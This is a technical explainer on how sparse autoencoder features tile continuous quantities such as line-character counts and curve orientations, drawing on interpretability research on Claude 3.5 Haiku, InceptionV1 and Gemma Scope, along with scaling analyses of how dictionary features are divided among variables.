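# How sparse autoencoder features tile continuous quantities with overlapping activation ranges

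## How a set of sparse features can represent a continuous quantity

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the internal activity of a larger neural network, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. A good feature responds to one thing that a person can name. But a quantity that varies by degrees, such as the number of characters in a line of text or the year of an event, often gets several features. Each is active over part of the range and overlaps with its neighbours, an arrangement called tiling.

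### From activity to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In transformers, the design behind most current language models, the residual stream is the most important of these vectors here. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the outputs of all earlier layers and the token's embedding, the vector with which the token enters the model. Each layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output to it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, and everything one layer passes to another has to fit into them.

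The encoder turns one such vector x into a much longer list of feature activations, f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc). Each feature's score is a weighted sum of the entries of x plus an offset, and the threshold function σ sets low scores to zero. The simplest version of σ, ReLU, sets every negative score to zero. The decoder rebuilds the vector as x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. It multiplies each feature's decoder direction, a column of W_dec, by that feature's activation, then adds up the results and the offset b_dec. The full set of features is called the dictionary.

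*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual training loss as ||x − x̂||² + λS(f), sometimes with auxiliary terms. The first term is the squared distance between the original x and its reconstruction x̂. S(f) grows with feature activity, and λ sets how much weight training gives to reducing that activity relative to reducing reconstruction error.

The main variants differ in how they enforce sparsity:

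- L1 autoencoders add up the activations and use the sum as S, which has the side effect of making the activations too small.
- TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest scores; Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4.
- JumpReLU autoencoders give each feature its own threshold, leave scores above it unchanged, and penalise the number of active features (L0) whatever their size.

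A crosscoder is related to the sparse autoencoder but spans several layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) tried a "weakly causal" version in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Each feature's encoder in this version takes its input from one layer, and its decoder reconstructs that layer and all later ones.

### Concepts as directions

Sparse autoencoders are based on the idea that a concept is a direction in activation space. This idea goes back to word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form of the hypothesis as one ray per concept, where a ray is a fixed direction scaled by a coefficient.

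A ray suits a concept that is present or absent, or present to a degree. It suits a scalar with many values much less well, because the vector's length already represents intensity. Chris Olah argued in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that if scaling a vector changes only the intensity of what it represents, then a change of meaning has to be a change of angle. If a model stored a character count as the length of one vector, a short vector could mean either a low count or a high count represented weakly.

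Olah's alternative is a continuous family of rays, one for each value, with the rays for neighbouring values nearly parallel. He suggested testing for such a family by checking whether intermediate values land in intermediate places, for instance whether "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Some evidence of this kind of ordered structure already existed. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) reported circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, and *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) showed curves for colours, years and dates. The second paper uses the word "feature" for the quantity itself, which it defines as a set of values with a distance between any two. "Underlying variable" is a safer name because it avoids confusion with the dictionary's features. The feature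 manifold is the curve or surface along which the network places the variable's values.

### Three ways to store a count

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line of text. It compares three ways to represent the counts from 1 to N: a single straight line, N orthogonal directions, and a curve in a few dimensions. Here N is 150, about the number of characters in a long line of text.

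Representing a count along a straight line takes only one dimension. But to tell 42 from 43 through the noise, the model has to keep some minimum gap between them, and if every count gets that gap, the vector for 150 is 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers handle this range of lengths badly because they rescale the residual stream to a standard size before a layer processes it, and after rescaling, even an infinite straight line covers at most 180 degrees. A straight line also limits what later layers can compute. Multiplying the count by the line width gives a number that keeps rising with the count, with no natural point at which to signal that the line of text is nearly full.

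A quantity with a short range is easier to represent along a straight line. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that in some open models more than 90% of the variance for bracket depth, which ran from 0 to 10, lay along one principal component, the direction of greatest spread.

Giving each count its own orthogonal direction solves the resolution problem completely, because all the vectors have the same length and any two are equally far apart. But this uses 150 dimensions for one small fact, in a residual stream that many other facts share. It also loses the order of the counts. The vector for 42 is as far from the vector for 43 as it is from the vector for 150, so an estimate that is off by one gives a vector unrelated to the correct one.

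If the vectors representing different counts lie on a curve, they can all have the same length, with neighbouring counts close together and distant counts further apart. A circle in two dimensions does this, but fitting 150 counts on it puts neighbours very close together. With more dimensions, the curve can be longer while staying the same distance from the origin. For example, a hypothetical curve in six dimensions could go once round one circle, twice round a second and three times round a third as the count increases across its range.

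| Encoding of 150 counts | Dimensions | Gap between neighbours if no vector is longer than 1 | Longest vector if the gap must be 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray from the origin | 1 | 0.007 | 150 |
| Orthogonal directions | 150 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| One circle | 2 | 0.04 | 24 |
| Three circles at once | 6 | 0.09 | 11 |

The six-dimensional curve has thirteen times the resolution of the ray and uses a twenty-fifth of the dimensions that the orthogonal code needs. However, unrelated values interfere with each other on this curve. The cosine similarity of two counts (1 for parallel vectors, 0 for perpendicular ones) drops to about −0.44 when they are 31 apart and returns to 0 when they are 50 apart. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing. They argue that a rippled curve of this general kind is the best compromise between using few dimensions and keeping values distinct.

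### Tuning curves and tiles

A sparse autoencoder trained on such a network has to describe the curve with straight decoder directions, only a few of which are active at a time. To find out how it does this, researchers use tuning curves, which come from neuroscience. *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (Butts and Goldman, 2006) defines a tuning curve as a plot of a neuron's average firing rate against some property of the stimulus. A feature's tuning curve plots its average activation against the value of the underlying variable. The interval over which the feature is active is its activation range, or receptive field.

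Bhalla and colleagues define tiling as a set of localised features with overlapping ranges whose joint activity encodes position along the manifold. Several papers note the resemblance to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. *Efficient sensory coding of multidimensional stimuli* describes a trade-off that gives a reason to use a population of neurons. A broadly tuned neuron covers many values, but its response changes too slowly to separate them well, while a narrowly tuned one identifies a single value but leaves most of the range uncovered.

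Activation ranges alone do not fully describe a tiling, because two dictionaries could have features with identical ranges but quite different decoder directions. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* makes the general point with the days of the week. The interesting finding is that they lie on a circle in the right order, which a list of seven separate features would not show.

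### Why the ranges overlap

Suppose ten features divide the 150 counts into blocks of fifteen, with no overlap, and each feature is either on or off. The reconstruction then has only ten possible positions and jumps from one to the next. Every count from 46 to 60 gets the same reconstruction, which is too coarse to determine whether a five-letter word still fits on the line.

Graded activations do not let this scheme represent more values. While only one feature is active, the reconstruction (leaving aside the decoder's constant offset) can only move along one ray, which changes the intensity but not the value. Overlap helps even with on/off features. If each range overlaps the next, ten stretches have one active feature and nine have two, which gives nineteen positions. Combining overlap with graded activations helps much more, because the proportion between two neighbours can then shift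 smoothly from all of the first to all of the second, moving the reconstruction through every position between them.

Butts and Goldman's work on neurons fits this. When noise is low, nearby stimuli are easiest to tell apart on the slopes of a tuning curve, because the response hardly changes around the peak. With overlapping curves, a neighbour's slope can cover the place where one curve is flat. (When noise is high the advantage moves to the peaks, so the argument for slopes has its limits.)

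If two features have unit decoder directions 60 degrees apart, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.5, 0.87), and activations of 0.7 and 0.3, their weighted sum is (0.85, 0.26). Its squared length is 0.7² + 0.3² + 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × cos 60° = 0.79, so its length is about 0.89. It points 17 degrees away from d₁, a little over a quarter of the way to d₂.

The reconstruction points in a sensible direction but is too short. If the network keeps its values at distance 1 from the origin, the reconstruction falls 0.11 inside the curve. As long as the two activations add up to 1, the reconstruction lies on the straight chord between the two decoder directions, while the true values lie on the arc. To reach the arc at this angle, both activations have to grow by an eighth, to about 0.79 and 0.34. More generally, reconstructing a value at θ degrees from d₁ requires activations of sin(60° − θ)/sin 60° and sin θ/sin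 60°, so each tuning curve is a piece of a sine wave. Gurnee and colleagues saw roughly sinusoidal profiles in the character-count features of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Whether training scales the activations up depends on the penalty. L1 penalizes the sum of the activations, which would rise here from 1 to 1.13, so it pushes the autoencoder's reconstruction to fall short of the arc. TopK and L0 training do not penalize the size of the activations.

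Spacing the features more closely also shrinks the gap between the chord and the arc. The gap is widest where two neighboring features have equal activations of 0.5. There it is 0.13 when the features are 60 degrees apart and 0.015, about a ninth as much, when they are 20 degrees apart. The closer spacing takes three times as many features to cover the same stretch.

However, scaling corrects the length only where the curve stays in the plane that the two directions span, and a curve that twists through six dimensions keeps leaving that plane. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, trained autoencoders on 150 synthetic manifolds whose curvature and number of dimensions they could vary separately. Curvature governed the error that remained at the largest dictionary size, while the manifold's own dimension governed how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew.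 On their account, stronger curvature shrinks the region each feature can cover.

### Network or method, and what the number means

Sparse autoencoders can produce tiling on their own, even when the data doesn't come from a network. Each point on a smooth curve defines a ray, and Olah noted that none of these rays is privileged, but an autoencoder has a finite number of decoder directions and has to put them somewhere. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on points from a circle rather than network activations, and the learned features still tiled the circle.

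Real networks may still have divisions of their own. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many features of transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input, match single neurons in the model. These features tend to reappear when training is repeated with a different random seed, while the others vary more. A tile that matched a neuron in this way would be hard to dismiss as a product of the dictionary. Where the tiles change between runs, the more likely explanation is that many different tilings describe the same manifold about equally well, which is how Bhalla and colleagues explain unstable dictionaries in general.

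A network can distinguish more values than there are tiles. In the example above, two features represent a whole arc of distinct positions, so ten features covering 150 counts would not show that the network has compressed the counts fifteen to one. The number of tiles could reflect how sharply the manifold bends, but it could equally reflect the penalty λ or the number of features available in the dictionary. A dictionary also doesn't have to tile. Bhalla and colleagues describe compact capture, in which one small, fixed group of features serves as coordinates for the whole manifold. They also divide tiling into shattering, in which features hardly overlap, and dilution, in which they have a great deal of redundant overlap.

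Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature at a time could reconstruct every activation perfectly by using a separate feature for every point. Such a dictionary would reveal no structure. The number of tiles can measure something about the network only if it eventually levels off as the dictionary grows.

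## Curve detectors in an image network

Individual neurons can also tile a variable. Researchers observed this in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, before sparse autoencoders came into use in this field. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same weights at every position in an image and produces a grid of activations. The network was trained only to sort photographs into categories, but several of its early layers contain neurons that respond to curves.

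Cammarata, Goh and colleagues spent months studying ten curve-detecting neurons in a layer called mixed3b for *Curve Detectors* (2020). Researchers disagreed at the time over whether neurons track anything a person could describe. Curves made a good test case because a computer can draw any kind of curve and only a few layers separate these neurons from the pixels.

### Ten neurons around a circle

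The underlying variable is the orientation of a curve. It spans a full 360 degrees because half a turn makes an upward-bulging arc bulge downward, whereas a straight line looks the same after half a turn. Each of the ten neurons has a preferred orientation, and its activation falls off on either side in a roughly Gaussian shape, with another neuron starting to fire as it stops.

The tuning is broad. Neuron 379, which the team examined most closely, has an activation range of roughly 90 degrees, since its value before the ReLU is close to zero for curves about 45 degrees from its preferred orientation and well below zero for curves further off. Ten neurons spaced evenly around the circle would be 36 degrees apart, so every orientation would fall within the ranges of two or three of them.

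The width also depends on how tightly the curve bends. A tight arc contains more orientations than a shallow one (a full circle contains all of them), so it activates a given neuron over a wider band. An orientation tuning curve therefore describes the neuron only at the radius used to measure it. The neurons respond to curves across a large range of radii, and respond much the same whatever the colour, brightness or texture.

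The network takes several layers to build neurons that each respond to a single, clean range of orientations. Curve neurons appear in four consecutive layers, the third of which is mixed3b. In the first two, they also respond weakly to curves 180 degrees from the preferred orientation, but this extra response is gone by mixed3b. In the fourth, some of the curve neurons are better described as detectors of particular objects, such as the tops of cups and pans.

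### How the team tested the neurons

In one test, an optimiser adjusted an image's pixels to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible. The result was always a curve, even when the team pushed the optimiser to produce varied images.

A neuron's strongest responses can be unrepresentative, so Cammarata also hand-labelled more than 800 photographs, drawn equally from each level of neuron 379's activity, without seeing the activations. The labels (curve, imperfect curve, unrelated image, and curve more than 45 degrees off) matched the activations well. But the neuron fires in only 11% of cases, and strong activations are very rare. When the team weighted each level of activation by its size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. Some of the remainder is probably labelling error, because tracing which parts of an image activated the neuron revealed faint curves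 that Cammarata had missed.

The team also drew curves of every orientation and a range of radii, a method borrowed from research on orientation-tuned neurons in the visual cortex. The best drawings raised activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Drawings of angles also activated the neurons when one side lined up with the preferred curve, but rounding off the corner made the response stronger. Barely visible changes in orientation or radius could shift a neuron's activation by several standard deviations, so a smooth tuning curve is an average over a much rougher response.

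In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) added evidence from the network's weights. They used the weights to work out how the network computes its curve detectors, then built artificial curve neurons by hand that respond much like the trained ones across radii and orientations. Being able to rebuild the neurons from a description is stronger evidence for that description than a correlation between activations and labels.

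Nearly all of this evidence concerns what makes the neurons fire, not how the rest of the network uses them. Later work on language models tested this kind of use directly. Gurnee and colleagues changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's line-breaking by replacing the activity representing one character count with the activity for another.

### The missing orientations

The ten neurons do not cover the circle of orientations evenly. *Curve Detectors* plots their responses with orientation as the angle and activation as the distance from the centre. The plot has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Other neurons, called double curve detectors, each respond to two very different orientations and help fill these gaps. The activation of one double curve detector alone does not determine which of its two orientations is present.

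Such mixed neurons are expected under superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons. If mixed3b did this, the missing curve detectors could exist as combinations that nobody would find by examining neurons one at a time.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for curve detectors with a sparse autoencoder. It was trained on 5 billion activation vectors from the layer's 5×5 branch, a group of neurons with filters of that size, where earlier work had found the curve detectors concentrated. The dictionary had eight times as many features as the branch has neurons. Because most positions in an image produce little activity, Gorton sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations.

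Gorton then tested the features on drawn curves of the kind used in 2020. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, while others filled several of the gaps by responding to orientations that had no neuron. Gorton plots a subset of these new features without giving a total or listing their angles, and describes the paper as a very early report of examples. The paper therefore shows that the dictionary has extra tiles, but not how many the full circle needs.

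One double curve detector, neuron 359, shows where some of the extra tiles could come from. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each of its two orientations and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was the autoencoder's mistake and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the third feature fell, while those of the other two rose.

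These results are good evidence that the layer distinguishes orientations between the neurons' preferred ones, but weaker evidence that the network has a separate unit for each. A curve halfway between two neurons' preferred orientations can activate both neurons, and an autoencoder can assign a feature to the direction of that mixture. Neuron 359 is a more persuasive case, because the dictionary separated two distant orientations that both activate it.

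Gorton's choice of branch also limits the result. In autoencoders later trained on the whole layer, many features spread across branches. Curve features were among the most concentrated, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weights in the 5×5 branch. A dictionary trained on one branch can therefore miss curve detectors that extend into the others.

Gorton's later paper, *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), studies the same layer with a method that treats a whole family of orientations together. The encoder takes the activations for one image, and the decoder reconstructs the activations for 32 rotated and reflected versions of it, so each feature has a separate decoder direction for each version. A single feature can then describe how the network's response to a curve changes as the curve turns, whereas an ordinary dictionary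 would use a separate feature for each range of orientations. The method requires researchers to know the symmetry in advance and be able to apply it to the input, which is easy for rotation but much harder for most concepts in text.

### A toy model of a circular variable

Two neurons would be enough to specify an angle if their activations represented its sine and cosine. One possible advantage of using ten is that they can represent several curves at once. Two arcs facing opposite ways would cancel out in a sine-and-cosine code, but separate neurons can fire for each arc.

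Chris Olah and Josh Batson examined the question with a small artificial network in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). Their model receives the activations of many input units, spaced evenly around a circle. It has to compress this list into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it, with a ReLU at the output. Each training example has a random angle θ and a random magnitude m. The unit at angle φ has the activation

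x_φ = m cos((φ − θ)/ℓ) if |φ − θ| ≤ ℓπ/2, and 0 otherwise.

The length scale ℓ sets how finely the model has to resolve the angle. At ℓ = 1, each example activates units across half the circle. At ℓ = 0.5, each example activates only units within 45 degrees of θ, which is about the tuning width of the curve neurons.

Neighbouring units get similar directions because the same examples activate them. With ℓ = 0.5, the activations of two units 10 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.94 across the training data. The similarity falls to 0.32 for units 45 degrees apart and to zero at 90 degrees. If the compressed code blurs 40 degrees into 50, the output is nearly right, because both units should have been active. Blurring 40 degrees into 130 activates units that should be inactive. The arrangement with the least error therefore puts neighbours close together and keeps distant units apart.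 Negative similarity between distant units does little harm, since the ReLU turns a negative output into zero.

On a plain circle, two directions 45 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.71, more than twice the 0.32 in the data. Separating them further requires extra dimensions, as it did for the character counts. The extra bends in the curve are the ripples that produce ringing.

In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Olah pointed out that these extra bends can mislead anyone who plots only the first few principal components. The plot may show a clean circle, with the remaining dimensions looking like noise, even though those dimensions keep neighbouring values distinct.

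Gurnee and colleagues, including Olah and Batson, report that Olah predicted such ripples from the toy model. Gorton then observed them in InceptionV1's curve detector features, in the August 2024 post *Curve detector manifolds in InceptionV1*. The match is useful because the toy model contains nothing specific to images, only a circular variable, units with overlapping activity and too few dimensions. The ripples are a property of the decoder directions and cannot be seen from activation ranges alone.

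The toy model is weaker evidence for tiling itself. Its input units were evenly spaced, with no divisions built in, but the learned representation still became discrete. Olah and Batson call this "emergent discretization" and suggest that it may be what researchers mean by features. They also call the results extremely preliminary, and they had seen hints that the representation was discrete at the smallest length scale because optimisation got stuck in a discrete arrangement when a smooth one was better.

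### Tiles without a dictionary

The ten curve-detecting neurons in mixed3b show that tiling can arise without a dictionary. Their preferred orientations follow from the network's own weights, and the 2020 study measured them without a sparse autoencoder. But tiles in a dictionary do not always correspond to neurons like these, since the synthetic circle that Michaud and colleagues used was not produced by neurons.

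One reason InceptionV1 tiles orientation may not apply to language models. Its ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons natural units for dividing up the circle of orientations. A transformer's residual stream has no such threshold on each dimension. The curve neurons are a precedent for any tiles found in a dictionary trained on a residual stream, but they don't prove that the model itself makes the same divisions.

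The curve detectors also don't give a reliable count of tiles, because there are ten neurons, an unstated number of extra features in Gorton's dictionary, and many near-duplicates in a larger dictionary that Michaud and colleagues trained on the same layer.

Orientation is circular, so it has no starting point to fix the positions of the tiles. If all orientations were equally common and nothing else distinguished them, turning the whole set of tiles by 10 degrees would cover the circle just as well. By contrast, Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divide the character count in nearly the same way, and they suggest that the start of the line anchors those features.

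In InceptionV1, the neurons may influence where the autoencoder places its tiles. Some of Gorton's features line up with known curve neurons, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the autoencoder could place its tiles anywhere. Photographs may also influence the placement, since they do not contain all orientations equally often. Points spread evenly around a synthetic circle provide neither influence.

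## A synthetic circle and the risk of endless tiling

Michaud and colleagues used their synthetic circle to study why tiling lowers the training loss. They then asked whether a few common variables could take up most of a large dictionary and leave too few features for everything else.

### Four, eight and twenty-four features

The training points lay on a circle of radius 1 in a plane, and the autoencoders used ReLU with an L1 penalty. Four features are enough to reconstruct every point on the circle. Two point at right angles to each other, and the other two point in the opposite directions, which are needed because activations cannot be negative. But when the dictionary had eight features, training spread them around the circle, each active over a shorter arc. With 24 features, the arcs were shorter still. The total loss fell only slightly as the dictionary grew, and levelled off after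 a few dozen features.

The extra features help by reducing the L1 penalty. An idealised calculation, which is not in the paper, shows by how much. For a unit vector at angle φ from the first of two decoder directions that are θ apart, the activations from the earlier 60-degree example become sin(θ − φ)/sin θ and sin φ/sin θ. They add up to more than 1 unless the vector points along one of the two directions. With four features, a vector halfway between two of them needs 0.71 of each, a total of 1.41. The average over the whole arc, with θ in radians, is

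mean L1 cost = (2/θ) tan(θ/2).

| Evenly spaced features | Angle between neighbours | Mean L1 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.273 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.055 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.006 |

The sum of the activations cannot fall below 1, because decoder directions of length 1 could not then build a vector of length 1. Going from four features to eight removes most of the excess over 1, and each further doubling removes about three quarters of what is left. With λ at 0.1, the value in the paper's later experiments on spheres, going from 4 to 24 features would lower the sparsity penalty by about 0.027.

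A trained encoder cannot match this ideal code exactly once there are more than four features. On a circle, a weighted sum followed by a ReLU gives a cosine with its lower part cut off, which has a rounded peak. The ideal tuning curve has a sharp corner at its peak, since it follows one sine wave on the way up and a different one on the way down. (With four features the two waves happen to coincide, and the encoder needs no offset.)

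With eight features, each active up to 45 degrees to either side, the rounded curves make the reconstruction 37% longer midway between two decoder directions than on one of them. Widening the ranges to 59 degrees either side evens out the length, but it introduces small errors of angle and gives a mean L1 penalty of about 1.10 instead of 1.055. That is still well below the penalty with four features, so tiling lowers the penalty even with a simple encoder, though by less and with more overlap.

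The same incentive exists for spheres of any dimension. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) considered vectors spread evenly over such a sphere and a dictionary with one direction per axis. This dictionary can already reconstruct every vector, but they proved that adding any other direction in the same space lowers the L1 loss, as long as λ is not too large and the activations are the best possible for each vector.

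Tiling also has no natural stopping point. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, points out that whenever two features jointly reconstruct a vector, a single feature pointing in the vector's direction could do so with less total activation. If the dictionary can grow without limit and the activations are ideal, the L1 loss is lowest when each ray of data has its own feature. Vectors of different lengths on the same ray can share a feature.

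In TopK autoencoders, a tight limit on the number of active features can also force tiling. Suppose a variable occupies a d-dimensional subspace and only k features may be active for it. If k is at least d, compact capture is possible. If k is smaller, Dalili and Mahdavi show that the number of features needed for an error of ε grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d−k)/k). For a circle with one active feature, cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times as many features. This is consistent with Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, where changing the number of features per reconstruction moved an autoencoder between compact capture, dilution and shattering on a mixture of synthetic shapes.

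However, allowing more active features than necessary doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder will capture a circle compactly. Dalili and Mahdavi also trained TopK autoencoders on a slightly noisy circle, with 256 features and four active at a time. Two active features would have been enough, but the trained features still responded to separate stretches of the circle. Dalili and Mahdavi's proof covers only the L1 loss, so it doesn't explain this result.

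### Dividing the dictionary between variables

A dictionary for a language model must cover a huge number of variables, and every extra tile on a common variable is a feature that could have represented a rare one. Michaud and colleagues studied this trade-off by adapting a model from Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024). The original model describes how a neural network would best divide its capacity between data clusters of very unequal size. In their version, the capacity is the dictionary's N features and the clusters are the network's underlying variables.

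Let p_i be the probability that variable i is present in a given activation vector, n_i the number of features that the dictionary devotes to it, and L_i(n_i) the average loss on it when it is present. The model assumes that each feature is active for only one variable, that its decoder direction lies in that variable's subspace, and that the subspaces of different variables are orthogonal. Squared errors in orthogonal subspaces add up, by Pythagoras's theorem, and so do the sparsity penalties of separate features. The expected loss is therefore a plain sum,

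Σ p_i L_i(n_i), with Σ n_i = N,

and training the autoencoder reduces to choosing the numbers n_i.

If every variable is simply present or absent, the first feature assigned to a variable cuts its loss from 1 to λ, and a second doesn't reduce it further. The best dictionary of N features therefore gives one feature to each of the N most common variables, and a dictionary twice as large covers twice as many variables.

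With a continuous variable, more features can keep helping. The model assumes that the loss falls as L(n) = n^−β, where a small β means a long, slow decline. It also assumes that when the variables are ranked from most to least common, their frequencies fall as p_i ∝ i^−(1+α). In the best allocation, one more feature has to save the same amount on every variable, or else moving a feature from one variable to another would lower the loss. The saving on variable i is β p_i n_i^−(1+β). Setting this equal for all variables gives

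n_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^−γ, where γ = (1+α)/(1+β).

A variable counts as found if its share is at least about one feature, and D(N) is the number of variables found. How D(N) grows depends on whether γ is above 1 (β < α) or below 1 (β > α).

If β is larger than α, then γ is below 1 and the shares fall slowly with rank. As the dictionary grows, the common variables hold a shrinking fraction of it. D(N) grows in proportion to N, and the total loss falls as N^−α, as it does when every variable is either present or absent. Tiling increases the number of features needed, but only by a constant factor.

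If β is smaller than α, then γ is above 1 and the sum of i^−γ over all variables is a finite number Z, however many variables there are. Variable i then gets about (N/Z) i^−γ features, a fixed fraction of the dictionary at any size. The last variable found is the one for which this equals 1, so its rank is (N/Z)^(1/γ), and

D(N) ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

The exponent is less than 1, so the number of variables found per feature falls towards zero as the dictionary grows, and the total loss falls only as N^−β.

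For α = 0.6 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 1.05/1.6, or about 0.66. A dictionary with ten times as many features would represent only about 4.5 times as many variables. In any large dictionary, about 40% of the features would represent the most common variable.

A single continuous variable can take up most of a dictionary. Michaud and colleagues simulated an allocation in which only the most common variable had a slowly falling loss, all others were present or absent, and α was 0.5. When β was far below α, a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million variables, and the other 97 million features tiled the manifold of the most common one. With β = 0.05, the rule of equal savings gives almost the same split. The three-millionth variable is about 5 billion times rarer than the first, so even the 97-millionth tile on the common variable reduces the loss as much as the first feature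 on the rare one.

### How slowly the loss falls

Whether this could happen in practice depends on β, which differs greatly between shapes. In the idealised calculation for the circle, the excess L1 penalty falls as the inverse square of the number of features, so further tiles soon reduce it very little. Higher-dimensional spheres have room for far more tiles, and Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on them was still falling at 10,000 features. Between 100 and 10,000 features, they measured a β of roughly 0.05 for spheres in six to eight dimensions.

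A rough geometric argument shows why dimension matters so much. If n features cover a sphere in d dimensions, the spacing between neighbours shrinks as n^(−1/(d−1)). For ideal codes, the excess loss shrinks as the square of the spacing, which gives an exponent of 2/(d−1). This is 2 for a circle but only 0.29 in eight dimensions. Brill has a similar formula, in which the exponent is a constant divided by the manifold's own dimension. The synthetic manifolds of Zaher and colleagues show the same pattern.

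The measured 0.05 is lower than 0.29 probably in part because it describes the total loss, which includes a penalty that tiling cannot remove. Only the removable part affects how features should be divided. With 0.29 instead of 0.05 in the example above, increasing the number of features tenfold would increase the number of variables found by a factor of 6.4 instead of 4.5. This result is less alarming, but β is still smaller than α.

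### When lengths vary as well

All of these spheres are hollow, with every vector the same length. In a real network, a vector's length can represent intensity, so Michaud and colleagues repeated the experiment with lengths ranging from 0.5 to 2. This time, the loss stopped improving at about 2d features, where d is the dimension of the subspace, with both ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders. The likely solution is compact capture, in which the features act as coordinates, with one for the positive and one for the negative direction of each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this probably the strongest argument against endless tiling.

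They do not work out why varying lengths have this effect. One plausible explanation is that a fixed offset gives a feature a different activation range at each length, because the encoder's score grows with the length of the vector. No single offset can therefore make the feature a narrow tile at every length. For example, take a feature from the 24-tile circle that activates within 15 degrees to either side for vectors of length 1. At length 2, its range grows to 61 degrees to either side, and below a length of 0.97 it never activates.

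An offset of zero avoids the problem, because the sign of a score does not depend on the vector's length. Each feature then covers exactly half the circle, and four features reconstruct every vector, whatever its length. The same construction in d dimensions uses 2d features, the number at which the loss levelled off.

Dorrell's analysis supports this explanation indirectly. It leaves out the encoder and assumes ideal activations. In that setting, only the number of rays matters, not the lengths of the vectors along them. Vectors with lengths from 0.5 to 2 lie on as many rays as vectors of length 1, so the L1 loss alone would still favour endless tiling. The limit in the experiments must therefore come from the encoder or from training that fails to find the best solution.

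TopK autoencoders would be a good test of whether the fixed threshold stops tiling when vector lengths vary. If the encoder has no offsets, doubling a vector's length doubles all the scores without changing their order, so the same features stay active. If the threshold is the cause, TopK autoencoders should be able to keep tiling.

An experiment by Dalili and Mahdavi seems to point the other way, but its dictionaries had hardly any spare features with which to tile. They mixed 256 synthetic variables with subspaces of 1 to 16 dimensions and trained TopK dictionaries of 4,096 features. That is only 16 features per variable, about twice the average dimension. With 64 active features, the dictionary used 8.1 features for a four-dimensional variable, 17.9 for an eight-dimensional one and 31.8 for a sixteen-dimensional one, again close to 2d.

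The same experiment also shows that a tight limit on active features can bring back extensive tiling, starting with the variables that have the most dimensions. Halving the limit to 32 raised the feature count for sixteen-dimensional variables from 31.8 to 647 and reduced the explained share of their variance from 93% to 47%. The four-dimensional variables still used about eight features.

Pairs of opposite features also occur in real dictionaries. Dorrell discusses earlier work on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, where very frequently active features came in pairs with opposite decoder directions. The pairs disappeared when the autoencoder allowed negative activations. Dorrell proves that for a single dimension, the best L1 dictionary needs at most two active features, however large the dictionary is. This is the 2d rule with d = 1.

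### Looking for endless tiling in real dictionaries

Nobody can measure α or β directly in a language model, so Michaud and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders trained on Gemma 2. To estimate α, they ranked the features of two dictionaries by how often they were active. Between the 100th and the 10,000th feature, the frequencies followed a power law with a slope of −0.74 in the dictionary of 16,000 features and −0.57 in the one of 32,000. From these slopes, they estimated α at about 0.5 to 0.7, assuming that each feature matches one variable.

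These numbers do not fit the paper's definition. If frequency is proportional to i^−(1+α), the slope is −(1+α), and the measured slopes give an α between −0.43 and −0.26. Any positive β is larger than these values, so at face value these dictionaries would be on the safe side of the threshold.

But taking the slope at face value may be misleading, because tiling changes the frequencies. Suppose a variable is present in 1% of activation vectors and 100 features tile it, with two active whenever it is present. Each feature is then active in only 0.02% of vectors on average. Heavy tiling turns a few very common variables into many rare features, which makes the slope shallower. A shallow slope would therefore appear if the variables' frequencies fell slowly, but it might also appear if they fell steeply and the dictionary tiled the common ones.

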